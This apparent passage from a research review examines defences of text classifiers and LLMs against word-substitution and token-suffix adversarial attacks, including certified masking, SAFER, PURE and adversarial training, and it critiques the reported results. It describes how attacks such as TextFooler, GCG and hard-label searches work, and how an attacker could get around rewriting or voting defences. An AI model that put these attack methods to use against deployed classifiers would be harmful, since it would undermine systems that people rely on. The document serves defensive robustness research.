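On AG News, augmentation doubled accuracy under TextFooler and barely reduced clean accuracy. Adding mixup brought no further gain, although Si and colleagues had found large gains from the same combination. On IMDB, augmentation raised accuracy under TextFooler to only 19.0% and hardly helped against BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues suggest that long reviews are harder to defend because they give the attacker more combinations to search.

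FreeLB++ did best in five of the six tests, which include a third attack, TextBugger. The exception was BERT-Attack on AG News, where RanMASK did best and FreeLB++ did no better than augmentation. With 1,000 attacked texts per test, differences of three or four points could be due to chance.

Augmentation also requires the defender to choose an attack in advance, which the embedding methods and RanMASK do not.

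### How FreeLB++ perturbs embeddings

PGD (projected gradient descent) and FreeLB never alter the words of a training text. They add a list of small numbers to each word's embedding, chosen to make the classifier's error as large as possible, and train the classifier to give the right label anyway. If X holds the embeddings of a text and δ the numbers added to them, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average of

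max L(θ, X + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The length ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in δ. The bound ε therefore limits the combined perturbation of all the words in the text.

Both methods find δ step by step. They compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the embeddings and take a step of fixed length α:

δ ← δ + α g/‖g‖

If the perturbation δ becomes longer than ε, PGD and FreeLB shrink it back to length ε. PGD then trains on the final δ, while FreeLB also uses the gradients from the earlier steps.

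Suppose the gradient is (0.6, 0) at "truly", (0, 0.8) at "wonderful" and zero at every other word, so its length is 1. A step of 0.1 moves "truly" by 0.06 and "wonderful" by 0.08. After ten steps in the same direction, the words have moved by 0.6 and 0.8, and the perturbation δ has a length of 1. If δ were limited to a length of 0.5, they could have moved by only 0.3 and 0.4.

FreeLB++ is FreeLB without the bound. The perturbation still can't grow indefinitely, because t steps of length α can't take it farther than tα. Li and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. They also tested several bounds on AG News, with these accuracies under attack:

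| Bound ε | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| None | 45.2% | 45.3% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

A larger bound helped PGD at least as much as it helped FreeLB, so PGD's poor result in the first table comes mostly from its small bound. Li and colleagues chose the number of steps for their own method, FreeLB++, after measuring its effect on accuracy under attack, but they ran most of the other defences with the settings from the original papers. Some of those defences might also have improved with tuning.

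Perturbing embeddings within the usual small bounds does little to protect classifiers of short sentences. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) reports results for DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, under the TextFooler attack. On SST-2, accuracy under attack was 8.6% without a defence, 8.7% with PGD and 10.3% with FreeLB. On MR, it was 9.9% without a defence, and both methods lowered it, PGD to 5.4% and FreeLB to 8.6%.

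### Does moving every word at once protect against multi-word attacks?

FreeLB++ may succeed because it perturbs every word's embedding at once, as a multi-word attack might. SP-Defense instead trains on texts with one changed word, and changing several words together often still fooled the classifier.

The geometry partly supports this idea. If each replacement moves a word's embedding by a distance r, then k replacements produce a δ of length r√k. When r is 0.5, δ has length 0.5 for one replacement, 1 for four and 1.5 for nine. A larger bound on δ therefore allows more simultaneous replacements.

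This explanation is conjecture, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it. FreeLB with a bound of 0.01 also shifts every word's embedding, yet it protects much less well against TextFooler, so shifting every word isn't enough by itself. Increasing the bound didn't improve FreeLB's protection against BERT-Attack, which can also change several words.

The perturbations may also have been smaller than real word replacements. Removing the bound on δ gave the same results as setting it to 1, which suggests that δ never grew longer than 1 in that experiment. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over a 44-word news item, moves each word by 0.15, probably much less than the distance to a synonym.

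Another possibility is that the training makes the classifier less sensitive to each word separately. In the additive model of word changes, that alone would protect against multi-word attacks, because a sum of smaller effects is less likely to exceed the margin.

Li and colleagues suggest a more general explanation, also tentatively. More steps may let training explore more of the embedding space, until the perturbed texts become too unlike the originals to be useful. Consistent with this, accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and at 10 for PGD without a bound, then fell.

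The embedding-perturbation studies varied the size of the perturbation but not the number of words moved, and they don't separate successful attacks that change one word from those that change several. Moving one, two or all of the words by the same total distance during training would directly test whether the number of words moved affects robustness.

### Masking words and taking a vote

RanMASK, which Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, describe in full, uses random masking both in training and afterwards:

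1. Fine-tune the classifier on texts in which a fixed share of the words, chosen at random, are masked.
2. To classify a new text, make many copies of it and mask the same share of words in each, choosing them at random every time.
3. Classify every copy and return the label that gets the most votes.

An attacker who has changed a few words can't control which ones stay visible. In many of the randomly masked copies, all the changed words are masked. In others only some remain, which often isn't enough to fool the classifier. BERT suits random masking because it learned to read texts with masked words during pre-training.

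The vote also makes a guarantee possible. Take a text of h words and masked copies that leave k words visible. There are C(h, k) ways to choose the visible words, where C(h, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of h. Now let an attacker replace d words. In C(h − d, k) of the copies, none of the replaced words is visible. Those copies are identical to the copies of the original text, so the classifier must give them the same labels as before. Only the remaining copies can change their votes, and their share of the total is

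Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

If the correct label has a share p of the votes on the original text, it keeps at least p − Δ after the attack. When p − Δ is above one half, no replacement of d words can change the result.

The invented review "The plot is thin but the acting is truly wonderful" has ten words. If each copy shows only two of the words, there are 45 possible copies, and a majority is 23 votes. Suppose the classifier labels 41 of them positive.

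| Words replaced | Copies that cannot change | Copies that might change | Positive votes in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 | 41 |
| 1 | 36 | 9 | 32 |
| 2 | 28 | 17 | 24 |
| 3 | 21 | 24 | 17 |

The label is safe against any two replacements, including TextFooler's "performance" and "terrific", but three might change the outcome of the vote. The argument doesn't depend on which words the attacker uses or how the search works, and it covers misspellings as well as synonyms. But it assumes the text keeps the same number of words, so it doesn't cover CLARE's insertions and merges.

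Starting with 41 positive votes is optimistic for this review because few of its word pairs would show that the writer liked the film. The pair "plot" and "but", for example, gives no sign of the writer's opinion. Leaving more words visible would make the copies easier to classify but would remove the guarantee. With five visible words, any single replacement appears in half of the copies, so the correct label could lose its majority even if it started with every vote.

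### How many words the guarantee covers

Zeng and colleagues report that, for more than half of the texts, no replacement of five words on AG News or two words on SST-2 can change the label. Both amount to about a tenth of an average text. The guarantee covers fewer words on SST-2, possibly because the sentiment of a short sentence may depend on one or two words, while a news item often contains many that indicate its topic.

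On news items, TextFooler's successful attacks change more words than that on average, and CLARE's change fewer.

The certificate relies on two estimates, the first of which is the vote share p. Long texts have too many possible copies to classify them all, so Zeng and colleagues classify a random sample and calculate a lower limit for p. The guarantee therefore holds with a chosen level of confidence rather than with certainty.

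The second is a refinement that extends the guarantee to more words. The correct label can't lose a vote from a copy that was already labelled incorrectly. If β is the share of correct votes among the copies that contain a replaced word, the correct label can lose at most βΔ. However, β depends on which words the attacker replaces, which the defender doesn't know. A follow-up study, *MaskPure* (2024), approximates β by p, the average over all copies. An attacker could pick words for which β is higher, so only β = 1 is safe for every attack.

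In a 44-word news item with 90% of the words masked, four words are visible, and replacing five words affects 39% of the masked copies. For a guarantee, the correct label then needs 89% of the votes if β = 1, but only 83% if β = p.

Some of the reported guarantees also seem too strong. The table gives *MaskPure*'s figures for RanMASK on AG News, and its last column is calculated from the masking rate. The certified number is a median, so it applies to about half of the texts.

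| Words masked | Accuracy | Replacements certified | Copies in which a given word is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 60% |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 40% |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 20% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 10% |

With 40% of the words masked, a replaced word is visible in 60% of the copies. Only the other 40% of the votes are safe from the change. That isn't a majority, so the theorem can't certify even one replacement. With 60% masked, it can certify at most one, not two. Either the estimates of β are too low or the method counts one replacement too many. Certifying five replacements with 90% masked is possible in principle, but that figure may be too high for the same reason.

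### The cost of voting, and a misleading benefit

Li and colleagues ran the classifier on 100 copies of each AG News item and 16 copies of each IMDB review. The copies can run in parallel, but 100 copies still take roughly 100 times as much computation as one. Heavy masking also lowered clean accuracy on AG News from 94.5% to 91.7%.

The way a defender combines the copies has a large effect on how robust the classifier appears. Li and colleagues usually averaged the classifier's scores over the copies, but they also tried majority voting. These are accuracies under TextFooler on AG News:

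| Defence | Averaged scores | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words masked | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words masked | 37.9% | 47.9% |

When nearly all the copies vote the same way, a harmful replacement may not change the vote count, so TextFooler gets no feedback that it is making progress. Much of the gain from voting may therefore come from hiding information from the attacker. The results for RanMASK with 5% masking support this explanation. Any replaced word is visible in 95% of the copies, so this version can't guarantee robustness, yet under voting it appears much more robust than the version with 90% masking.

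Li and colleagues recommend averaging the scores when testing a defence, because few attacks are designed for votes. An attacker might still do well against a voting classifier with a method that needs only the final label.

Random masking has since spread to other tasks. *RobustMask* (2025) applies it to models that rank search results.

### SAFER and the attacker's synonyms

SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), an earlier method, replaces words with random synonyms instead of masking them. It trains the classifier on the altered texts, a form of non-adversarial augmentation, then classifies many altered copies of each new text and takes a vote.

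The guarantee from random word replacement depends on how much the random copies of the original text overlap with those of the attacked text. Each word has a set of up to 100 replacements. If an attacker changes "film" to "movie" and the two words' sets share 98 of 100 members, each class's share of the vote can change by at most 0.02. For three such changes, the limit is 1 − 0.98³, or about 0.06. The attack cannot change the label if the correct class leads the next one by more than twice that limit.

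By this formula, 50 such changes would be far too many. But when a group of connected synonyms has fewer than 100 members, SAFER gives every word in it the same set. Replacing one of these words with another then doesn't change the distribution of random copies, so SAFER can certify some texts even if the attacker may change every word.

Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT under these conditions, while TextFooler reduced an ordinary BERT's accuracy to 20.1%. With a convolutional network, increasing the replacement sets from 20 words to 100 raised the share of certified reviews from 65.6% to 81.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.5% to 88.1%. With sets of 1,000 words, both figures fell to around 65% because the random replacements damaged the texts too much.

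All these guarantees assume the attacker uses only synonyms from a list the defender knows. When Li and colleagues gave the attacker and SAFER different lists, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB was 39.5%, less than half the certified figure. On AG News, giving SAFER the attacker's list raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 46.6%. RanMASK's guarantee covers fewer words but doesn't require the defender to predict which words the attacker will use.

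### Limiting the effect of each change

A newer approach adds a penalty to the training loss to limit how strongly each input number can affect the output. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, calculate a growth bound M_j for each number j in the input. The output F can't change faster than M_j when that number changes, whatever the rest of the input. If an attack changes the numbers by δ_j, it follows that

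|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_j |δ_j|

With fixed word embeddings, δ_j is zero for every word the attacker doesn't change, so the sum covers only the changed positions. Suppose F is the classifier's margin, currently 2.0, and three replacements can lower it by at most 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Together they can lower it by at most 1.8, so the label can't change. A fourth replacement that could lower the margin by up to 0.4 would bring the total to 2.2, and the label would no longer be guaranteed. The calculation resembles the earlier additive model, but it adds worst-case limits, so the bound holds even when changes interact.

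On IMDB, the penalty raised a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy from 0.2% to 76.8% under the PWWS attack and from 0.3% to 84.3% under PSO, without reducing clean accuracy. The attacker could choose from at most eight close synonyms per word.

Bouri and Saoud describe the 84.3% as certified accuracy, but it comes from a PSO search, which could have missed adversarial examples. For the LSTM, they also calculate the bound only for the last step in each reading direction. The bound therefore doesn't directly limit the effect of a word in the middle of a review, which reaches the last step through the network's internal state.

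Bouri and Saoud also report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB for a model that uses BERT, compared with 45.3% for FreeLB++. The two figures aren't comparable, because the FreeLB++ figure matches the result from Li and colleagues, who set their own limits on the attack, while Bouri and Saoud used TextFooler's default settings. Bouri and Saoud also kept BERT fixed and trained a smaller network on the vectors it produced. Changing one word alters BERT's vectors at every position, so the sum in the bound would no longer cover only the changed words.

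The second-order version, from Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limits how the effect of one change depends on another. It adds a term for each pair of input numbers:

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|

T_jk limits how much a change in number k can alter the effect of a change in number j. This seems well suited to multi-word attacks, where such interactions matter. However, the new formula never gives a tighter guarantee for the same network, because the first sum is already a valid limit and the extra terms can only make the total larger. Any benefit has to come from training with the additional penalty.

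The reported gains are large, but they depend on a change in the measure of accuracy under attack. Bouri and colleagues measure it only on texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so some of their figures are higher than the clean accuracy. The table shows the PWWS figures multiplied by clean accuracy, which converts them to shares of all texts. It shows the 2025 figures unconverted, on the assumption that they already refer to all texts.

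| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, 2025 → 2026 | PWWS, 2025 method | PWWS, 2026 method as reported | PWWS, 2026 method, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.6% → 88.4% | 76.8% | 86.1% | 76.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 90.2% → 79.4% | 76.3% | 80.3% | 63.8% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 73.0% → 66.4% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 58.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 72.8% → 63.3% | 66.2% | 88.6% | 56.1% |

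On this basis, the second-order method does clearly worse in three of the four cases and no better in the fourth. It also applies only to LSTMs and convolutional networks so far, so it cannot show how a fine-tuned BERT would respond to several changes.

### Removing the dominant direction

*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes PURE, a defence for transformers that uses neither adversarial examples nor perturbed embeddings. A transformer's output vectors for the words of a text often point in similar directions, and the researchers suspect that attacks exploit this. They therefore remove the vectors' first principal component, the direction in which the vectors are largest overall.

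If X holds one vector per word and v is the dominant direction, with length 1, the operation is

X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ

If two words have the vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1), the dominant direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). PURE then combines the remaining vectors using simple attention with no trainable parameters. Fine-tuning proceeds as usual with these steps in place.

The table shows results for BERT, with accuracy under attack in all but the first column.

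| Defence | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, PWWS | MR, TextFooler | MR, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 6.3% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 13.2% |
| PGD | 91.2% | 12.6% | 22.3% | 11.4% | 22.4% |
| FreeLB | 92.2% | 10.8% | 20.9% | 7.3% | 17.5% |
| SAFER | 91.8% | 7.6% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 17.4% |
| PURE | 90.9% | 30.4% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

PURE did much better than the other methods, but lost about one point of clean accuracy on SST-2. In a speed test, it increased training time by 20%, whereas PGD more than tripled it. The comparison doesn't include FreeLB++, the strongest embedding method in the tests by Li and colleagues. SAFER may have been at a disadvantage. It classified texts as fast as an ordinary BERT in the speed test, which suggests that it ran without its vote over many copies of each text.

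Wang and colleagues also compared PURE with adversarial data augmentation on SST-2. They added between one and four adversarial examples for each training text, which made the training set two to five times its original size. Robustness improved but levelled off at around four to five times the original size. None of the augmented classifiers was as robust as PURE. Three attacks succeeded on an average of 58% of texts against PURE, compared with 82% against an ordinary BERT.

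Some of PURE's advantage may come from randomness. To save time, PURE estimates the dominant direction with a random method, so the same text can get slightly different scores from run to run. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2. On MRPC, a paraphrase-detection dataset, it fell from 17.2% to 3.9%, barely above the 2.3% for an ordinary BERT. Clean accuracy on MRPC also fell, from 82.2% to 75.8%, so the exact version may have trained badly on that dataset.

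Wang and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes it harder for attackers to find effective changes. An attacker could try to counter this by submitting each candidate several times and averaging the scores. Testing the defense against this attack would show how much protection remains.

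## Do the findings hold for larger models and for augmentation written by language models?

Replacing words can still fool classifiers with billions of parameters. Larger models are often harder to attack, but not on every task or with every attack. Adversarial training works on models of up to about 12 billion parameters, although the main evidence comes from attacks that add tokens to a text instead of replacing its words. Little evidence so far suggests that paraphrases written by large language models make better training data than simple word replacements.

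### Replacing words in larger models

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models from the T5, OPT and Llama families and attacked them by replacing words with synonyms. T5 has an encoder that reads the whole text and a decoder that writes the answer. OPT and Llama have only a decoder, which reads from left to right. All three gave their label as a word, such as "positive".

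The attack extends Meng and Wattenhofer's geometric method, using gradients to choose which word to replace. It runs for a set number of cycles, so it can change many words. The table gives its success rates against models that had no adversarial training. In MRPC, the task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Model | Parameters | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
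| T5 | 60 million | 84.9% | 73.0% | 95.9% | 58.1% | 59.5% |
| T5 | 770 million | 83.1% | 94.0% | 77.7% | 29.0% | 24.6% |
| T5 | 11 billion | 66.0% | 76.7% | 92.0% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| OPT | 125 million | 23.0% | 15.9% | 21.8% | 25.9% | 27.9% |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 18.6% | 12.9% | 15.5% | 28.3% | 28.0% |
| OPT | 13 billion | 15.0% | 18.5% | 11.6% | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Llama | 7 billion | 13.5% | 15.3% | 11.0% | 21.6% | 23.3% |
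| Llama | 13 billion | 13.0% | 15.7% | 11.9% | 17.7% | 26.6% |

In both the T5 and OPT families, the attack succeeded less often against the largest model than against the smallest on every dataset except SST-2. The modification rate, the share of words the attack had to change, was also higher for the largest model on all five datasets. For OPT on IMDB, it rose from 3.7% to 6.7%, or from about eight words to 14 in an average review. The two Llama models hardly differed.

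Two of the figures for the largest T5 are doubtful. Its IMDB results are identical to those in another of the paper's tables for Flan-T5, a version trained to follow instructions. That table lists an attack success rate of 47.5% for the ordinary T5. On AG News, the reported accuracies imply a success rate of 8.1% rather than the reported 15.3%. Both corrections would strengthen the case that larger models are more robust.

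Model family often mattered more than size. On IMDB, SST-2 and MRPC, the smallest OPT was far harder to fool than the largest T5, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. Yang and colleagues conclude that decoder-only models are more robust, but the families also differ in their training data, and the low success rates on OPT and Llama may partly reflect a weak search by the attack. When the researchers gave the smallest OPT a classification head, a final layer that scores only the possible labels, the attack's success rate on IMDB rose from 23.0% to 31.5%. They suggest that this layer makes it easier for the attack to find a damaging direction.

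More efficient ways of fine-tuning and storing the models made little difference. On IMDB, reducing the precision of the numbers in a model from 16 bits to 4 changed the success rate by less than two points for both models tested.

Some of the altered texts are poor. In one MRPC pair, "install a new culvert" became "mount a nouvelle drains". Loose synonyms are a particular problem on MRPC because they can change whether the two sentences mean the same thing.

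### Different attacks give different answers

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) report in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* that attacks on Google's Gemma models were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. They fine-tuned BERT and two sizes of Gemma to recognise partisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours, then ran eight attacks on about 400 texts per task. They set no limit on queries and no common limit on how many words an attack could change.

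The 27% refers to a score that multiplies success by two measures of similarity between the original and the altered text. On false claims, the best attack scored 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against the larger Gemma model. Success rates alone are more mixed. The next table gives the share of correctly flagged texts that each attack got the classifier to accept as credible. Each entry lists BERT, then Gemma with 2 billion parameters, then Gemma with 7 billion.

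| Task | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | 85% / 89% / 40% | 95% / 95% / 55% | 20% / 34% / 5% |
| Propaganda | 77% / 66% / 65% | 79% / 85% / 78% | 64% / 38% / 29% |
| False claims | 49% / 38% / 40% | 62% / 76% / 80% | 27% / 8% / 3% |
| Rumours | 70% / 86% / 90% | 69% / 93% / 100% | 56% / 35% / 31% |

The larger Gemma resisted DeepWordBug, which misspells words, better than BERT did on all four tasks. Against attacks that replace words, it did much better than BERT on partisan news but worse on rumours. On false claims, it did better against TextFooler but worse against BERT-Attack. Each figure covers at most about 200 texts, so small differences are unreliable. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the researchers trained all of BERT's parameters but only a small set of added ones in Gemma.

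Some of BERT-Attack's successes may be invalid. For each task, Przybyła and colleagues examined the 20 highest-scoring examples from its attacks on a small recurrent network. The edits substantially changed the meaning of five of the fact-checking examples and eight of the rumour examples, sometimes by altering a name or a number.

### Classifiers that return only an answer

A large language model can also classify texts without fine-tuning. The user describes the task in a prompt, adds the text, and converts the model's answer into a label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes attacks on these classifiers.

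If the answer comes without probabilities, the attacker is in the hard-label setting, where TextFooler's search doesn't work directly. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) presents a word-substitution attack that uses the model's stated confidence in place of probabilities, and compares it with several other attacks. One asks the model to replace words with synonyms and checks whether the result fools it, making up to twenty attempts. Another, SSPAttack, replaces many words at once until the label flips, then restores as many of the originals as it can and swaps the remaining replacements for closer synonyms. Because it starts this second stage with a text that already fools the model, it doesn't need probabilities to tell whether a partial change is helping.

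Some benchmarks exclude generative models. The largest model tested in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* is an encoder with 567 million parameters. The paper leaves out Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B because they were less accurate than BERT on unaltered texts, and argues that high accuracy under attack means little if a classifier is poor without one. That is a fair reason to exclude weak classifiers, but it doesn't apply to large models in general, since a fine-tuned Llama with 7 billion parameters reached 96.8% on SST-2 in experiments by Yang and colleagues.

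### Adversarial training against added tokens

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough study of model size and adversarial training, but it uses a different kind of attack, which leaves the original text unchanged and adds a short string of tokens, usually at the end. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The tasks included detecting spam, classifying IMDB reviews and judging which of two chatbot conversations was more harmless.

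They ran three attacks:

- *RandomToken* adds ten random tokens and draws ten new ones until the label flips or it runs out of attempts.
- *GCG* (greedy coordinate gradient) also adds ten tokens. In each round it uses gradients to shortlist replacements for them, tests 128 single-token changes and keeps the best.
- *BEAST* builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven best partial strings at each step.

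The added strings are usually gibberish. One that GCG attached to an ordinary work email included "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched".

Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On IMDB, ten rounds of GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the task of choosing the longer of two words. Larger Qwen models seemed more robust on IMDB and the harmlessness task, but not on spam.

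Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more training texts, added the altered texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the original data. As the model improved, they increased GCG's search iterations from 8 to 64. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further training cut it to below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or rose.

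Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each round required more. Where larger models started out more robust, they stayed ahead, but adversarial training didn't widen their lead. Attackers also gained more from extra computation than defenders did. When a model received twice as much adversarial training, an attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep GCG's success rate on spam at 2%. Larger models took more computation to attack, however, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues.

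They also tested whether the protection carried over to other attacks:

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 rounds | GCG, 128 rounds | Protection carried over at all sizes |
| GCG, 10 tokens | BEAST, 25 tokens | Protection carried over at all sizes |
| RandomToken | GCG | Success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models; larger ones gained less |
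| GCG at the end of the text | GCG nine-tenths of the way through | Large models kept most of the protection; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start | No size gained reliable protection |

In the second row, training used 10 added tokens and the attack added 25, so protection did extend to a longer attack. But BEAST is also the weaker attack, so this doesn't show that training on 10 tokens protects against 25 tokens chosen by an equally strong search. The third row resembles the earlier results, in which random edits gave BERT-sized classifiers little protection against a searched attack.

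These findings may not apply to attacks that replace words. An added string leaves the original text intact, so a classifier can learn to ignore gibberish at the end. The failure against strings at the start fits that explanation. A synonym in the middle of a sentence is harder to recognise as an attack, and it removes a word the classifier may have relied on.

### One edit in training, hundreds in the attack

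The closest recent test of whether protection extends to longer attacks is in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, which covers search models and reward models (models that rate a chatbot's answers). Several of its training methods make a single edit to each text, such as swapping one token, and then penalise any rise in the score. If s(x) is the score of the original text and s(x′) the score of the edited one, the penalty is proportional to

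max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

An edit that raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5 adds 0.25 to this term, while one that lowers the score adds nothing.

The attacks can make up to 512 edits. At each step they keep the 16 best versions of a text and try 16 new edits on each, so a full search tests 131,072 candidates. Smaller searches made the models look more robust than they were. Combining several training methods could protect models better than even a method that targeted the attack used in the test.

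The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of edits, because it has no matching models trained on several edits per text. Hundreds of replacements may also make an irrelevant passage relevant, in which case a higher score is correct.

None of the studies found for this report compares one-word with multi-word training on classifiers with billions of parameters under a fresh word-replacement attack. It is therefore unclear whether the weak transfer from one-word to multi-word attacks seen with BERT also occurs in large models.

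### Paraphrases as training data

A large language model can rewrite a whole sentence fluently, while a rule such as synonym replacement often produces awkward text. But better training texts do not necessarily make a classifier more robust.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tests such paraphrases directly. Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters paraphrased every passage or answer in a training batch, and the training penalised any difference between the two scores:

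(s(x′) − s(x))²

This penalty also applies when the score falls, unlike the penalty for edited texts. The researchers left paraphrasing out of their combined method because it had improved robustness very little.

Like back-translations, paraphrases may contain few of the rare words that attacks such as TextFooler introduce. In the *MPAT* experiments, training BERT on paraphrases protected it less than training it on random synonym replacements.

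There is still little evidence. The scoring experiment trained models to give paraphrases similar scores, which differs from adding them to a classifier's training set with their original labels. No 2025 or 2026 study found so far compares paraphrases by a large language model with rule-based replacements as training data for the same classifier and then runs new attacks on it. The results also don't cover language models told to write difficult variants instead of ordinary paraphrases. Such variants might contain more of the rare words that attackers use, but the model would also be more likely to change the true label.

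### Rewriting a text before classifying it

A defender can also use a language model after training, by rewriting each text that arrives. O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, do this in three steps:

1. Show a language model the new text along with examples from the classifier's training distribution, and ask it to rewrite the text as if it were one of them. Repeat this to get several versions.
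2. Run the classifier on the original text and on every rewritten version.
3. Average the probabilities for each class, or take a vote.

The invented classifier gave the altered review "The plot is thin but the performance is truly terrific" a 0.38 probability of being positive. If three rewritten versions get 0.81, 0.74 and 0.67, the average of the four is 0.65, so the review is labelled positive again.

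Training on rewritten texts happens once and adds no computation when the classifier is used. Rewriting texts at test time works even when the defender can't retrain the classifier, but every new text needs several calls to a language model. Like random masking, test-time rewriting combines predictions for altered copies of a text, but it offers no guarantee of robustness because a language model may rewrite the original and the attacked text quite differently.

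O'Brien and colleagues tested the method on texts from sources other than the training data, such as tweets for a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The method raised BERT's accuracy on these texts by an average of 4.5 percentage points, with the largest gain in toxicity detection (7.2 points) and the smallest in news topics (1.2). Back-translation raised average accuracy by 2.9 points, while inserting or substituting individual words lowered it slightly.

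These results measure robustness to unfamiliar writing, not to an attack that searches for changes that fool the classifier. One of the toxicity datasets contains adversarial comments, but they are a fixed set, so they have the same weakness as replayed examples. In a fresh attack, the attacker would query the whole system, including the rewriting step, and look for changes that still fool the classifier after rewriting. As with PURE, randomness could hinder this search without making the classifier more robust.

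To save computation, O'Brien and colleagues also tried rewriting only the texts on which the classifier was unsure. They measured this by the entropy of its probabilities:

H = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

Entropy is highest when the classifier gives every class the same probability and zero when it gives one class all the probability. Skipping texts with low entropy cut the number needing a rewrite by 58% and kept most of the benefit. However, an attacker could get around this rule by changing words until the classifier misclassified the text with high confidence. For example, the rule would skip "Spotless performance by the actor", which BERT misclassified with full confidence.

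Rewriting can also remove the evidence that a classifier needs. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tests paraphrasing as a defence for detectors that distinguish human from machine-written text, using 100 documents of each kind and five paraphrases per document. It reports AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. The defence lowered the AUROC of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered texts, and from 0.96 to 0.77 on texts that an attacker had already paraphrased. The attack alone hadn't weakened the detector. The defence weakened it because a paraphrase carries the style of the model that wrote it. A film review's sentiment or a news item's topic should survive rewriting better than its author's style.
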